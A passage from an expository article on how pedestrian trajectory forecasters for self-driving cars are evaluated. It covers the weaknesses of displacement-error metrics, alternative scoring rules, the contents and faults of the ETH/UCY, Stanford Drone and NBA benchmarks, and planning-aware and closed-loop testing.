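Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Minimum-of-N*, warn that the minimum-of-N metric may encourage models to scatter their predicted paths. Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Implicit*, note that successive leading models on ETH/UCY differed by only about 1 centimetre of ADE. An error in the recorded positions could produce a difference that small, as could repeating the random sampling and reporting the best result.

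### Drawing one path instead

Uhlemann and colleagues tested five learned models on ETH/UCY, first with 20 predicted paths per pedestrian and then with one, since a planner usually works with one. They also limited how much of each pedestrian's past the models could see, and measured how long the models took to make predictions.

| Model | ADE, best of 20 | ADE, one path | ADE, one path from one observation | Median run time |
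|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | – | 0.52 m | – | 0.15 ms |
| Trajectron++ | 0.27 m | 0.56 m | 0.57 m | 131 ms |
| Social-Implicit | 0.33 m | 0.73 m | 1.11 m | 1.7 ms |
| Social GAN | 0.48 m | 0.77 m | 0.76 m | 4.0 ms |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.89 m | 1.94 m | 49 ms |
| Y-Net | 0.40 m | 1.12 m | 3.76 m | 82 ms |

AgentFormer was the best model with 20 paths and the second worst with one. No learned model beat constant velocity. (The researchers could not reproduce Y-Net's published accuracy, so its results may be too poor.)

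This test penalises models that express uncertainty, because for some of them the single path was a random draw rather than the model's best guess. Even when a model's distribution is exactly right, the squared error of a random draw from it is, on average, twice the squared error of its mean. Scoring one random path therefore favours models that always predict the mean, while scoring the best of 20 favours models that spread their predictions widely. A fairer one-path test would use the path with the highest probability under the model, as Uhlemann and colleagues did where they could.

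The differences came mainly from how the models handled people who were standing still. The learned models all tended to predict movement that didn't happen, in various directions, while the constant velocity model predicted that these people would stay almost where they were. That forecast is partly why the simple model did better, but it fails when someone starts to walk, and it would be wrong for the woman at the kerb. In the example Uhlemann and colleagues show of people changing from one state of motion to another, no model predicted the change.

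The column for a single observation represents someone who has just come into view. Trajectron++ and Social GAN were almost as accurate with one observation as with eight, but AgentFormer's error more than doubled and Y-Net's more than tripled. The single observation could include velocity, which a car's tracker would first have to estimate. The researchers also didn't retrain the models for short histories, and filled the gaps with zeros or repeated values, so different training might reduce the added error. The standard score doesn't show this problem because the benchmark always supplies eight observations.

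Displacement error also does not measure how long a model takes to produce a forecast. Trajectron++ had the lowest single-path error of the learned models and was the slowest. It took a median of 131 milliseconds per scene on a data-centre graphics card, excluding data preparation, so a car that needs a new forecast every 100 milliseconds could not use it in that form.

### Scoring the whole distribution

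Several alternatives judge everything a model forecasts instead of its luckiest path. The most established is negative log-likelihood (NLL). If $f_k$ is the probability density that the model forecasts for step $k$, then

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log f_k(p_k).$$

A lower score is better. The score is low when the model assigned a high probability density to the place where the pedestrian ended up, and very high when it assigned that place a density near zero. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities.

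Mohamed and colleagues proposed a pair of measures instead. The average Mahalanobis distance (AMD) gives the distance between the forecast's mean $\mu$ and the truth in units of the forecast's own spread. For a single bell curve with covariance $\Sigma$, the distance at one step is

$$M = \sqrt{(p-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(p-\mu)}.$$

The researchers point out that a model could lower its AMD by making its forecasts too vague to be useful. They therefore add the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), which is the forecast's variance in its widest direction, and use the mean of AMD and AMV as an overall indicator. *Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Based on Social Interactions Learning With Random Weights* (2025) reports both metrics alongside ADE and FDE.

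The earlier example, where half the pedestrians stay at the kerb and half end up 6.7 metres into the road, shows how differently these measures can behave. The table compares four forecasts of the pedestrians' final position along the line from the kerb into the road. Each narrow peak has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the broad peak has a standard deviation of 3.36 metres.

| Forecast | NLL | Mahalanobis distance | Largest variance | Mean of the last two |
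|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two narrow peaks, at the kerb and across the road | 0.9 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| One narrow peak at the kerb | 45.4 | 6.7 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| One narrow peak halfway | 22.8 | 6.7 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| One broad peak halfway | 2.6 | 1.0 | 11.3 | 6.1 |

NLL ranks the correct, two-peaked forecast first by a wide margin, but the combined indicator ranks it last because the published formula measures distance from the mean of the whole forecast. That mean lies in the middle of the road, where nobody in the example goes. The indicator also adds AMD, which is in standard deviations, to AMV, which is in square metres, so switching from metres to feet could change a ranking. AMD and AMV work much better when the forecast has one peak, but a car depends most on the forecast when there are two.

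ADE and FDE do no better on this example. A single path that always ends at the kerb has the same average FDE, 3.36 metres, as one that always ends halfway across the road.

NLL also has weaknesses. Many models output sample paths rather than a probability density, so the evaluator has to estimate the density by smoothing the samples, and Mohamed and colleagues show that the result depends on the smoothing method. A developer can also improve the score without learning anything about pedestrians. Spreading 1% of the probability evenly over 20 metres of road adds only about 0.01 to the NLL of a good forecast, but it caps the NLL of a bad one at 7.6. In the table, the narrow peak at the kerb has an NLL of about 90 for its worst outcome.

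Weng and colleagues object that NLL gives a model no credit for a plausible alternative that didn't happen. This is true for any single pedestrian, but over many pedestrians in similar situations the alternatives do happen, and a model that gave them the right probabilities gets a better average score. The objection is strongest when the data contain few such situations.

Li and colleagues keep displacement error but score it in a way that doesn't depend on one choice of $N$. Their metric, the area under the curve (AUC), is the expected minADE of $K$ paths picked at random from the model's output, summed over every $K$. For the two paths in the opening example, the expected error is 2.08 metres with one path and 0.52 with both, for a total of 2.60. Finet and colleagues similarly recommend plotting the error for every number of paths and paying most attention to the number a planner can handle,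 such as five. AUC penalises scattered guesses, but it also gives developers a reason to drop a rare crossing path, because that path worsens the score each time the pedestrian stays where she is.

Even proper scoring rules may miss important differences between predictors. In *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?*, Wirth, Krane and colleagues trained pedestrian predictors in several ways, and some produced visibly more sensible distributions. Three scoring rules borrowed from other fields did not reflect the difference made by training on the largest error instead of the mean error. That difference did appear in a statistical test of whether pedestrians ended up inside the forecast regions as often as the model implied. The researchers concluded that position and uncertainty need separate evaluation and that they could not yet offer one metric for both.

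### Scoring people together

Ordinary minADE uses the best predicted path for each person separately. Suppose a model predicts two futures for a man and a woman walking side by side. In the first, its error is 0.1 metres for him and 0.9 metres for her, and in the second these errors are reversed. The minADE is 0.1 metres because it combines his path from the first future with hers from the second, even though each future has an average error of 0.5 metres.

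Weng and colleagues promote joint versions of the two scores, JADE and JFDE, which choose one future for everybody. With $M$ people in the scene,

$$\text{JADE} = \min_{n}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{ADE}_i^{(n)}.$$

For the couple, this gives 0.5 metres. When the researchers rescored leading models on ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, the joint errors were often twice the usual ones. They then added a joint term to an existing model's training objective. On ETH/UCY, this improved JADE and JFDE by 7% over the previous best and cut the rate of collisions between forecast pedestrians by 16%.

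Joint scores stop the evaluator from choosing the best prediction separately for each pedestrian, but the evaluator still chooses the best of 20 predicted futures for the whole scene after seeing what happened. They also give everyone in the scene equal weight, so a model can improve its score by forecasting 30 people in a square more accurately even if its forecast for the one person beside the road gets worse.

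Collision rate measures how often forecast pedestrians bump into one another. It doesn't count collisions with the car, so it isn't a direct measure of safety. It is a useful test of realism, because real people seldom collide, but definitions vary so much that figures from different papers are hard to compare. Suppose two of three forecast paths overlap at one of the 12 steps. Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025), in *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, count people who collide at least once, which gives 67%. Da Silva Martins and colleagues count pairs of people at each step, which gives 2.8%.

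Collision measurements also depend on the assumed size of a person. Alia and colleagues treat each person as a disc with a radius of 0.2 metres, whereas Weng and colleagues use 0.1 metres. Alia and colleagues found that people in dense crowds stand closer together than the larger discs allow, so the metric counts collisions that did not occur. Da Silva Martins and colleagues avoid this by setting the collision distance for each dataset so that the recorded paths produce no collisions, but this makes datasets harder to compare.

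Avoiding collisions in a forecast can make the predicted positions less accurate. In very dense crowds, an earlier method that penalised collisions reduced their rate from 51% to 39% but raised ADE from 0.26 metres to 0.32. Alia and colleagues adapted the size of the discs to the crowd and improved both measures, though the collision rate fell only to 47%. If people are standing apart, a forecast that they will all stay put has a collision rate of zero, even though it predicts no movement.

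### Counting large errors

Counting the bad forecasts addresses the problem of averaging more directly. Avineri and colleagues did this with inD, a set of drone recordings from German intersections. They used recordings of 2,099 pedestrians at one unsignalled intersection near a park in Aachen. Their networks observed 1.6 seconds of movement and forecast the next 2.4. The researchers counted how many of 59,095 test forecasts had errors above 1 metre.

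| Network | ADE | FDE | ADE above 1 m | FDE above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary training | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, extra weight on large errors | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| The same training, plus time to collision and crossing zones | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

During training, errors above 1 metre in either coordinate counted only 1.2 times as much as usual. Between the first row and the last, the number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 metre fell by 57%, but overall ADE fell by only 12%.

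They would also have missed how much error remained. Even the best network was off by more than 1 metre at the final step in 9.6% of forecasts, and its average error in those cases was 1.54 metres. An error of that size could easily turn a predicted collision into a predicted miss, depending on its direction, which the count does not record.

The counts look more precise than they are. The researchers tested on a fifth of the usable pedestrian tracks, at most about 420 people, and started a new forecast every 0.2 seconds, so each person supplied about 140 overlapping forecasts on average. The 107 bad forecasts could come from only a few people, and the drop from 161 to 107 could reflect better forecasts for one or two of them.

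A threshold is also easy to exploit. Reducing an error from 1.05 metres to 0.95 removes it from the count but makes almost no difference to a car. The count also doesn't change when an error grows from 1.1 metres to 5, so a developer can lower it by improving borderline cases and giving up on the hardest ones. Avineri and colleagues also report the size of the errors above the limit, which makes this harder to hide. They chose the 1-metre limit for the study and state that it is not a validated boundary between safe and unsafe forecasts.

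### The case for displacement error

Most critics of displacement error still use it, for good reasons. It needs only recorded positions, with no map, car or planner, and it avoids the smoothing methods, body sizes and thresholds that complicate the alternatives. The result is in metres when the data are. It also takes little enough computation to run after every round of training, unlike a test inside a complete driving system.

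Displacement error can also reveal serious faults. One simple network in the study by Avineri and colleagues had an ADE of 25.9 metres over 2.4 seconds, which is enough to reject it without a subtler metric. Schöller and colleagues discovered the networks' bias towards one walking direction through displacement error on the Hotel scene. Finet and colleagues call minADE and minFDE "useful but insufficient", which seems right for development, where an engineer wants to know the same day whether a change broke anything.

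The mean ADE limits how common large errors can be. Since no error is negative, the share of forecasts with an ADE of at least $a$ cannot exceed the mean divided by $a$. With a mean of 0.234 metres, at most 6.4% of the tested forecasts could have been at least as bad as the one for the woman at the kerb. This bound is loose and covers only the people in the test data. A minADE gives no such bound for the path the planner uses.

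Comparability is the weakest part of the defence. Schöller and colleagues report an ADE of 0.39 metres for the constant velocity model on ETH/UCY, while Uhlemann and colleagues report 0.52 for what should be the same formula on the same scenes. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of tracks, because Schöller and colleagues included people with as few as two future positions to predict, and short forecasts tend to have small errors. Social GAN's best-of-20 score varies even more, from 0.32 metres in Schöller and colleagues' paper to 0.48 in Uhlemann and colleagues' and 0.61 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues, partly because the papers tested different versions of the model. Comparisons are much more reliable when one group runs every model on the same tracks with the same code. A lead of 1 centimetre between models in different papers means very little, because a single model's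 score can differ by 29 centimetres from one paper to another.

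## What do ETH/UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and NBA data contain?

An error score measures a predictor's accuracy only for the people in the test recordings. Most pedestrian predictors are tested on ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, which show people crossing campuses, pavements and shopping streets. Many papers also use tracking data from NBA basketball players.

| | ETH/UCY | Stanford Drone Dataset | NBA |
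|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Zurich and Nicosia | Stanford University campus | Basketball arenas |
| Date | 2009 (ETH), 2007 (UCY) | 2016 | 2016 |
| View | Fixed, elevated cameras | Hovering drone | Several cameras around the court |
| Size | 54.5 minutes, about 2,000 people | 5 hours, about 19,000 road users | 626 games, over 350 players |
| Who or what moves | Pedestrians | Pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders, cars, buses | Ten players and a ball |
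| Units | Metres | Pixels | Metres |
| Task | See 3.2 s, forecast 4.8 s | See 3.2 s, forecast 4.8 s | See 2 s, forecast 4 s |
| Best ADE / FDE, best of 20, November 2026 | 0.15 / 0.22 m | 6.85 / 10.65 px (two different models) | 0.69 / 0.86 m |

The scores come from the comparison that Xu and colleagues published with SpecFlow, and most of the sizes come from the survey by Finet and colleagues.

### ETH/UCY

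*OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces the ETH half of ETH/UCY to a 2009 paper on tracking people in video, and the UCY half to crowd simulation. Neither half was made to test self-driving cars. *STRIDE* (2026) lists the five scenes: a university entrance (ETH) and a hotel pavement with a tram stop (Hotel) in Zurich, and a campus (Univ) and a shopping street (Zara1 and Zara2) in Nicosia.

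The ETH/UCY scenes cover small areas. According to *STDDN* (2026), ETH measures 80 by 20 metres, Hotel 50 by 30 and Univ 23 by 25, and 528 people pass through Univ in 216 seconds. Schöller and colleagues count 1,950 pedestrians across all the scenes, while Finet and colleagues count 2,206, perhaps because papers discard different tracks.

The same camera filmed Zara1 and Zara2 at different times, as Giuliari, Hasan and colleagues (2020) note in *Transformer Networks for Trajectory Forecasting*. A model tested on one has therefore already trained on the same street. Holding out either scene doesn't show whether the model works in a place it has never seen, which is the purpose of holding out a scene.

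Researchers keep using ETH/UCY largely because its wide use lets them compare a new model's score with those of older models. Finet and colleagues count 1,350 citations of it since 2020, against 109 for inD, a dataset recorded at German intersections.

SpecFlow's best-of-20 errors range from 0.10 metres at Hotel and Zara2 to 0.29 at ETH. In October 2026, *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* reported an error of 0.29 metres for a single forecast. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) gives an extreme example of the gap between the best path and the rest. On the ETH scene, a model called SingularTrajectory has an ADE of 0.35 metres for the best of 20 paths and 1.47 metres averaged over all 20.

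A good score on ETH/UCY shows only that a model can predict ordinary walking in an open space a few seconds ahead when given clean tracks. Even then, the score means that one of the model's 20 guesses is usually close to the true path. This is useful to know, but it doesn't establish how the model would perform at a kerb.

### The Stanford Drone Dataset

The Stanford recordings are more varied. Amirian and colleagues describe 60 video sequences from eight parts of the campus, showing cyclists, skateboarders, cars and buses as well as pedestrians. *Quantifying the Complexity of Standard Benchmarking Datasets for Long-Term Human Trajectory Prediction* (2020) ranked scenes by how varied their movement patterns are, and placed Hotel low, Zara in the middle and a Stanford scene called deathCircle high.

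Published descriptions of the dataset disagree about its size. Finet and colleagues count 1,036 pedestrians. *MGF* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 scenes, while *TSCA-Net* (2026) reports more than 185. Some of these figures probably describe different selections from the same footage.

Most papers take their training and test data from TrajNet, a public forecasting challenge. Chen and colleagues found other papers that reprocessed the videos or split the same files differently. Xu and colleagues test on 2,829 short clips.

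The Stanford Drone Dataset gives positions in pixels, without the projection matrices that would convert them into metres, according to *Diverse Yet Consistent* (2026). An error of 7 pixels therefore can't be compared with a braking distance or the width of a car without an estimate of the scale. Some groups use a metric version. In *How many Observations are Enough?*, Monti, Porrello and colleagues (2022) measured an ADE of 0.69 metres for a constant-velocity model and 0.63 metres for their own network, with one forecast per person.

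In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the intention-aware diffusion model has the lowest ADE, at 6.85 pixels, and a 2024 model called PPT has the lowest FDE, at 10.65. SpecFlow scores 7.38 and 11.57. Its developers suspect that its errors are higher because it uses only positions, while kerbs, entrances and walkable areas steer people in ways that eight past positions don't reveal. If they are right, predicting well on the Stanford data depends partly on accounting for the layout of a place, which a car also needs to do.

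A good score on the Stanford Drone Dataset shows that a model can predict varied campus movement seen from above. It shows much less about how well the model predicts pedestrians near cars, even though the footage includes cars. *TSCA-Net*, for example, scores only predictions for pedestrians, and the few who encountered a moving vehicle barely affect the average over all of them.

### NBA player tracking

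The NBA data contain the positions of ten players and the ball, recorded by an optical system called SportVU. They include no pedestrians, roads or cars. The usual task is to predict 4 seconds of play from the previous 2.

Schöller and colleagues' experiment with neighbours' future positions suggests that ETH/UCY is a poor test of whether a model captures interaction. NBA data is useful because it provides a much harder test. *Encore* (2026) chose the data for "intense interactions beyond collision avoidance", and *Diverse Yet Consistent* points to frequent, abrupt changes of intention. A model that forecasts ten players well has learned something about how people's movements depend on one another.

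What a model learns from NBA data may not transfer to pedestrians near cars. Defenders try to block attackers, and attackers try to mislead them, whereas a pedestrian at a kerb usually wants the driver to understand what she is about to do. Players also run, stay within a marked court, always number ten and don't respond to traffic lights. A good score on NBA data is evidence about a method's ability to predict several people's movements jointly, but it is almost no evidence that a car will avoid pedestrians.

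By these scores, three years of work have improved longer forecasts but left accuracy over the first second, on which late braking depends, about the same. At 4 seconds, SpecFlow's ADE is 0.69 metres, compared with 0.81 for LED, a diffusion model from 2023. At 2 seconds the figures are 0.33 and 0.37, and at 1 second both are 0.18.

### What the recordings leave out

The largest gap is in interactions between pedestrians and cars. *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the interactions in ETH, UCY and the Stanford data as pedestrian with pedestrian. Few or no people in the recordings speed up, wait or turn back because of an approaching vehicle, or wait for a signal. Kerbs may be visible in the footage, but a model that reads only positions has no information about them. Because researchers film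 ordinary days, the recordings contain almost nothing about collisions with cars or the seconds before them.

Filming from a roof or a drone also avoids two problems that self-driving cars face. A car's cameras move as it drives, and because they sit at about pedestrians' own height, they lose sight of people behind obstacles such as parked vans.

Giuliari and colleagues tested a mild version of this by deleting the latest positions from the input, using data from TrajNet, which includes parts of ETH/UCY and the Stanford set. Removing the last three positions (1.2 seconds) raised the ADE from 0.36 metres to 0.50, and removing the last six raised it to 0.67. When the model kept the newest position but lost the six before it, the error was only 0.41. A pedestrian who has just reappeared is therefore much easier to forecast than one who is still hidden.

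The benchmark tracks also lack detection errors, because people corrected them by hand. Monti and colleagues instead fed their network the output of an automatic tracker on the Stanford videos. The ADE rose from 0.64 to 1.38 metres in one scene, Nexus, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 in another, Hyang. A tracker in a car works from a different view, so these figures don't carry over directly, but they show that the error measured on clean tracks can be about half the error measured on tracker output.

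Darkness and bad weather also appear to be missing. Peng and colleagues' comparison lists no night, season or weather conditions for ETH, UCY or the Stanford data, and the NBA data comes from brightly lit indoor arenas.

### Faults in the ETH/UCY benchmark

ETH/UCY has problems even as a test of ordinary walking. Chen and colleagues trace most of them to the fact that researchers combined it from separate sources. It therefore has no official rules for dividing or scoring the data, and results produced under different rules appear in the same table.

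The best-known fault is that the ETH video runs too fast. Giuliari and colleagues report that an earlier group noticed this and got better results by sampling positions at shorter intervals. Giuliari's group saw a similar improvement in its own tests but kept the faulty timing so that its scores would remain comparable with those of other groups.

Two versions of the ETH scene are therefore in circulation. Chen and colleagues label them 10 and 6 frames per second, but the version labelled 6 has more frames (8,908 against 5,492). This would make sense if the labels were actually the gaps between samples, with one version keeping every tenth video frame and the other every sixth. If every sixth frame gives the correct 0.4-second steps, every tenth frame gives steps of 0.67 seconds, and a "4.8-second" forecast on that version actually covers 8 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would then appear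 to be jogging at 2.3 m/s.

Papers also divide the data differently. Chen and colleagues found that SoPhie used fewer training scenes than usual and that another generative model, MG-GAN, set aside part of the test data. Y-Net and two other models came with processed data that don't match the common benchmark, but without the scripts needed to explain the difference.

Y-Net's reported errors differ widely between papers. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) lists it at 0.18 metres, which would put a 2021 model second only to SpecFlow, but Uhlemann and colleagues got 0.40 when they ran Y-Net themselves. On the ETH scene, its listed errors of 0.28 and 0.33 metres are lower than SpecFlow's 0.29 and 0.45. Xu and colleagues leave Y-Net out of their ETH/UCY table, which is defensible given the mismatched data.

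The most serious fault was in the code of an early version of Trajectron++, which computed velocities partly from the next position, so the model's input contained some information about the future it was meant to forecast. Giuliari and colleagues listed its best-of-20 ADE as 0.21 metres, and the corrected figure in Chen and colleagues' table is 0.31 metres.

Several later models were built on the same code, including MID, a diffusion model whose corrected figure is also 0.31. Xu and colleagues' table from November 2026 still lists it as 0.21.

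### Do these faults explain the two constant velocity scores?

Monti and colleagues got 0.53 metres and broke the figure down by scene. Their result helps to reconcile Schöller and colleagues' 0.39 metres with Uhlemann and colleagues' 0.52.

| Scene | Schöller and colleagues | Monti and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.58 m | 1.07 m | 0.49 m |
| Hotel | 0.27 m | 0.32 m | 0.05 m |
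| Univ | 0.46 m | 0.52 m | 0.06 m |
| Zara1 | 0.34 m | 0.43 m | 0.09 m |
| Zara2 | 0.31 m | 0.32 m | 0.01 m |
| Average | 0.39 m | 0.53 m | 0.14 m |

The ETH scene accounts for 70% of the gap. Using two versions of the video would produce about this pattern. If errors grew in proportion to time, stretching each step from 0.4 to 0.67 seconds would raise an error of 0.58 metres to 0.97, most of the way to 1.07, and in practice errors grow slightly faster than that. With an ETH error of 0.58, Monti and colleagues' average would have been 0.43. The short tracks that Schöller and colleagues kept could plausibly explain the other 4 centimetres.

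This is an inference from the scores, but I would be surprised by another main cause.

 Uhlemann and colleagues' 0.52 is so close to Monti and colleagues' average that the same explanation probably covers it.

The choice of dataset version can change how models appear to rank. For the ETH scene, Monti and colleagues list errors of 1.07 metres for constant velocity, 0.63 for a recurrent network, SR-LSTM, and 0.56 for a transformer, STAR. According to Chen and colleagues, SR-LSTM and STAR both used the version with more frames. With the 0.58 metres that Schöller and colleagues report, constant velocity would beat SR-LSTM and nearly match STAR.

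These differences are large compared with the gaps between leading models. In Xu and colleagues' table, SpecFlow leads by 0.04 metres, and the next nine models all have errors between 0.19 and 0.21 metres. Switching the ETH version would change the average of a typical model in that group by about 0.03 metres, which is more than the 0.02 metre range of the group. The future leak made a difference of 0.10 metres. SpecFlow's lead is more reliable than the ranking below it, because SpecFlow comes first in all five scenes and a fault in the ETH video can't explain its lead in the other four.

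A shared scoring server removes most of these problems. TrajNet does not publish the true test paths, and it accepts one forecast per person. In July 2020, Giuliari and colleagues' transformer had the lowest published ADE there, at 0.356 metres. That was only 1.5 centimetres lower than the 0.371 metres scored by a version of the 1995 social force model. Social GAN ranked 36th, at 0.561 metres.

### Datasets from the road

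Several datasets do record traffic. *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) compares some of them by size and by the share of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

| Dataset | Place and view | Size | Vulnerable road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| inD | Four German intersections, drone | 10 hours, 11,500 trajectories | 43% |
| nuScenes | US and Singapore, moving car | 5.5 hours, 4,300 trajectories | 23% |
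| Waymo Open Motion | US cities, moving car | 574 hours, 7.64 million trajectories | 10% |
| DeepUrban | Three German sites and San Francisco, drone | 12 hours, 208,300 trajectories | 95% |

Waymo's 10% still comes to more than 700,000 trajectories, hundreds of times the number of pedestrians in ETH/UCY. Argoverse 2, which is not in Selzer and Flohr's table, also contains data collected by cars driving in US cities. PIE and its predecessor JAAD contain video from a camera inside a car and focus on the pedestrians ahead, including whether they intend to cross.

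Recordings from a car include hidden pedestrians, sensor noise and, in nuScenes, night and bad weather. But Peng and colleagues note that encounters between pedestrians and vehicles make up only a small part of such data and mostly happen where traffic rules are clear. A drone over a junction records both the pedestrian and the vehicle in every encounter but, like the Stanford drone, doesn't capture what makes people hard to see from a car. Of these datasets, inD could replace ETH/UCY most easily, since *DD-MDN* (2026) uses it for the same forecasting task.

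DeepUrban has the highest share of pedestrians and cyclists, but 90% of its trajectories come from one place, a three-way junction in Munich with heavy crowds and frequent jaywalking. Selzer and Flohr cut the recordings into 5,604 clips of 20 seconds. The clips total 31 hours but come from 12 hours of footage, so the trajectory count may include the same people several times. Only 1,553 clips contain a vehicle that moves at least 5 metres, the minimum for planning tests. Adding Munich data to nuScenes lowered ADE by 44%, but this headline result is for vehicles.

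Peng and colleagues built the PINNS dataset to capture the missing encounters between pedestrians and vehicles. They started with more than 6,000 minutes of public surveillance video from four places, including a crossroads in Tokyo and a street in Surat Thani, Thailand, and kept the stretches where pedestrians and vehicles mixed closely. The dataset includes snow, rain and night scenes, but only 457 pedestrians and 189 vehicles. The annotators left out stationary objects, which could exclude a person who waits at the kerb for a whole clip.

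Trajectron++ had an ADE of 0.96 metres for the pedestrians in PINNS. Peng and colleagues compare this with earlier results of 0.22 to 0.71 metres on the five ETH/UCY scenes and conclude that close encounters with vehicles are harder to forecast. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference if the earlier results include the future leak. Uhlemann and colleagues measured 0.56 metres for a single predicted path from the same model. Converting surveillance images into ground positions also adds an average error of 0.28 metres, nearly twice SpecFlow's ADE on ETH/UCY.

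The most useful number for a safety argument would be the count of conflicts in each dataset, meaning encounters in which a car and a pedestrian would have collided or nearly collided if neither had reacted. The comparisons by Finet, Selzer and Peng and their respective colleagues don't include this count for any dataset. PINNS comes closest by reporting the smallest distance between pedestrians and vehicles. This distance is most often between 3 and 8 metres at its American and Japanese crossroads and much shorter in Surat Thani. However, distance alone doesn't identify a conflict, because many of the vehicles at the crossroads are stationary.

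Counting encounters between pedestrians and vehicles would not be hard. inD, DeepUrban and PINNS all contain tracks of both, and Herman and colleagues' study of time gaps shows that such encounters can be measured. Until dataset publishers provide this count, a developer who reports a low error on road data can't say how many of the forecasts were for pedestrians the car might have hit.

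## Does a lower prediction error make the car drive more safely?

Two forecasts with the same error can affect a self-driving car's driving very differently. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) compared two wrong forecasts of an oncoming vehicle, both with an average displacement error of 0.075 and a final displacement error of 0.15. In one forecast the vehicle veered into the self-driving car's path, and in the other it steered away. The sensitivity of the car's plan to the forecast was 0.90 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

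They used this sensitivity to weight the error. They began with a cost for the car's driving, the kind of sum that a planner minimises. It combined the distance to the goal, the control effort, and two terms that rise as the car gets close to another vehicle's current or predicted position. They then set the importance of each term so that low-cost driving resembled 64 example drives. The gradient of this cost with respect to a predicted position shows how much the cost would change if the forecast moved slightly, and its size $g$ is the sensitivity. In the example, they weighted each road user's error like this:

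$$\text{piADE} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\big(1+\max(0,\; g_a - g_a^{\text{true}})\big)\,\text{ADE}_a.$$

Here $A$ is the set of road users and $g_a^{\text{true}}$ is the sensitivity to the path that road user $a$ really took, which was 0.57. The forecast that veers into the car's path gets a weight of 1.33 and the other a weight of 1. (The paper says that the first scores 25% higher, but by this formula it scores 33% higher, and the second scores 25% lower.)

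The weight rises only when a forecast makes someone look more important to the car than they turn out to be. Suppose the woman at the kerb steps out after the predictor forecast that she would stay. The sensitivity is high for her real path and low for the forecast one, so the weight stays at 1, and a missed crossing counts no more than in ordinary ADE. Using the absolute difference between the two sensitivities would help, giving the forecasts in the example weights of 1.33 and 1.36. Ivanovic and Pavone present their metric as a proof of concept and tested it only on simulated vehicles, with a cost function that covers one step ahead.

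Herman and colleagues' pedestrian measure is the share of entries into the car's comfort zone that the model predicts, so missed crossings lower the score. It covers only moments when the time to collision is below 5 seconds, so people deep in a park don't affect it.

In a toy crossing scene, average displacement error (ADE) ranked the forecasts almost backwards. The perfect forecast, with three possible futures, had the worst ADE (3.22). A forecast with a single peak had the best (2.64) but caught the fewest entries into the comfort zone.

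The two measures agreed much better on real recordings. The researchers tested eight versions of one network on 500 pedestrians, varying whether it received a map, the pedestrian's head and body direction, and the pedestrian's distance from the car. For forecasts 4 seconds ahead, versions with lower ADE generally caught more entries, with a correlation of about −0.84 based on the published figures. In one exception, adding distance to the version with a map reduced ADE from 2.19 to 2.13 metres, but the share of entries caught fell from 91.2% to 87.2%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so that drop may be due to chance.

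### Pedestrians react to the car

Both measures can be computed from recordings, in which nobody reacts to the car under test. This is called open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the predictor runs inside a driving system whose actions change what happens next.

Suppose that in a recording, the driver slowed down and the woman at the kerb crossed. A predictor that forecasts she will wait scores badly. But a car using that predictor would keep its speed, and she would probably see it coming and wait, as predicted. Each predictor changes how the car drives, which changes how people around it behave. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, call this difference between behaviour in the recording and behaviour on the road the dynamics gap.

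(The example also shows why accuracy in closed loop isn't the same as safety. The forecast came true because the car didn't give way. If she had stepped out without looking, the car might have hit her.)

Tran and colleagues measured the gap in SUMMIT, a driving simulator with simulated pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They tested eight predictors, ranging from a constant-velocity model to two networks that use a map, LaneGCN and HiVT. They left out two others that were too slow to run in closed loop. They trained the models on data from the same simulator, so a difference between training and test environments can't explain the results.

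Each experiment tested every predictor in 50 scenarios with a 50-metre route. The experiments used two planners, both of which controlled only the car's speed. RVO is a simple planner that uses the predicted movements of other road users to avoid collisions and ignores uncertainty. DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and for how other road users may react to the car.

The researchers found no reliable link between ADE on recorded simulator data and driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with higher errors tended to produce better driving, though this could be chance because only eight predictors were tested. Scoring only the best of six predicted paths didn't make the error a reliable guide to driving performance either. The link was much stronger when they measured ADE during the simulated drives.

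For each change to the error measure, the table shows how far the correlation between prediction error and driving performance moved in the expected direction.

| Change to the error measure | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure it in closed loop | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score several paths instead of one | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Count only road users who may affect the car's plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Include road users with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
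| Total discrepancy | 1.00 | 1.65 |

The paper's main result is that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the discrepancy with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT, calculated by dividing the first row by the last. The changes in each column add up to more than the total, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. With RVO, for example, scoring several paths removes 70% of the discrepancy on its own.

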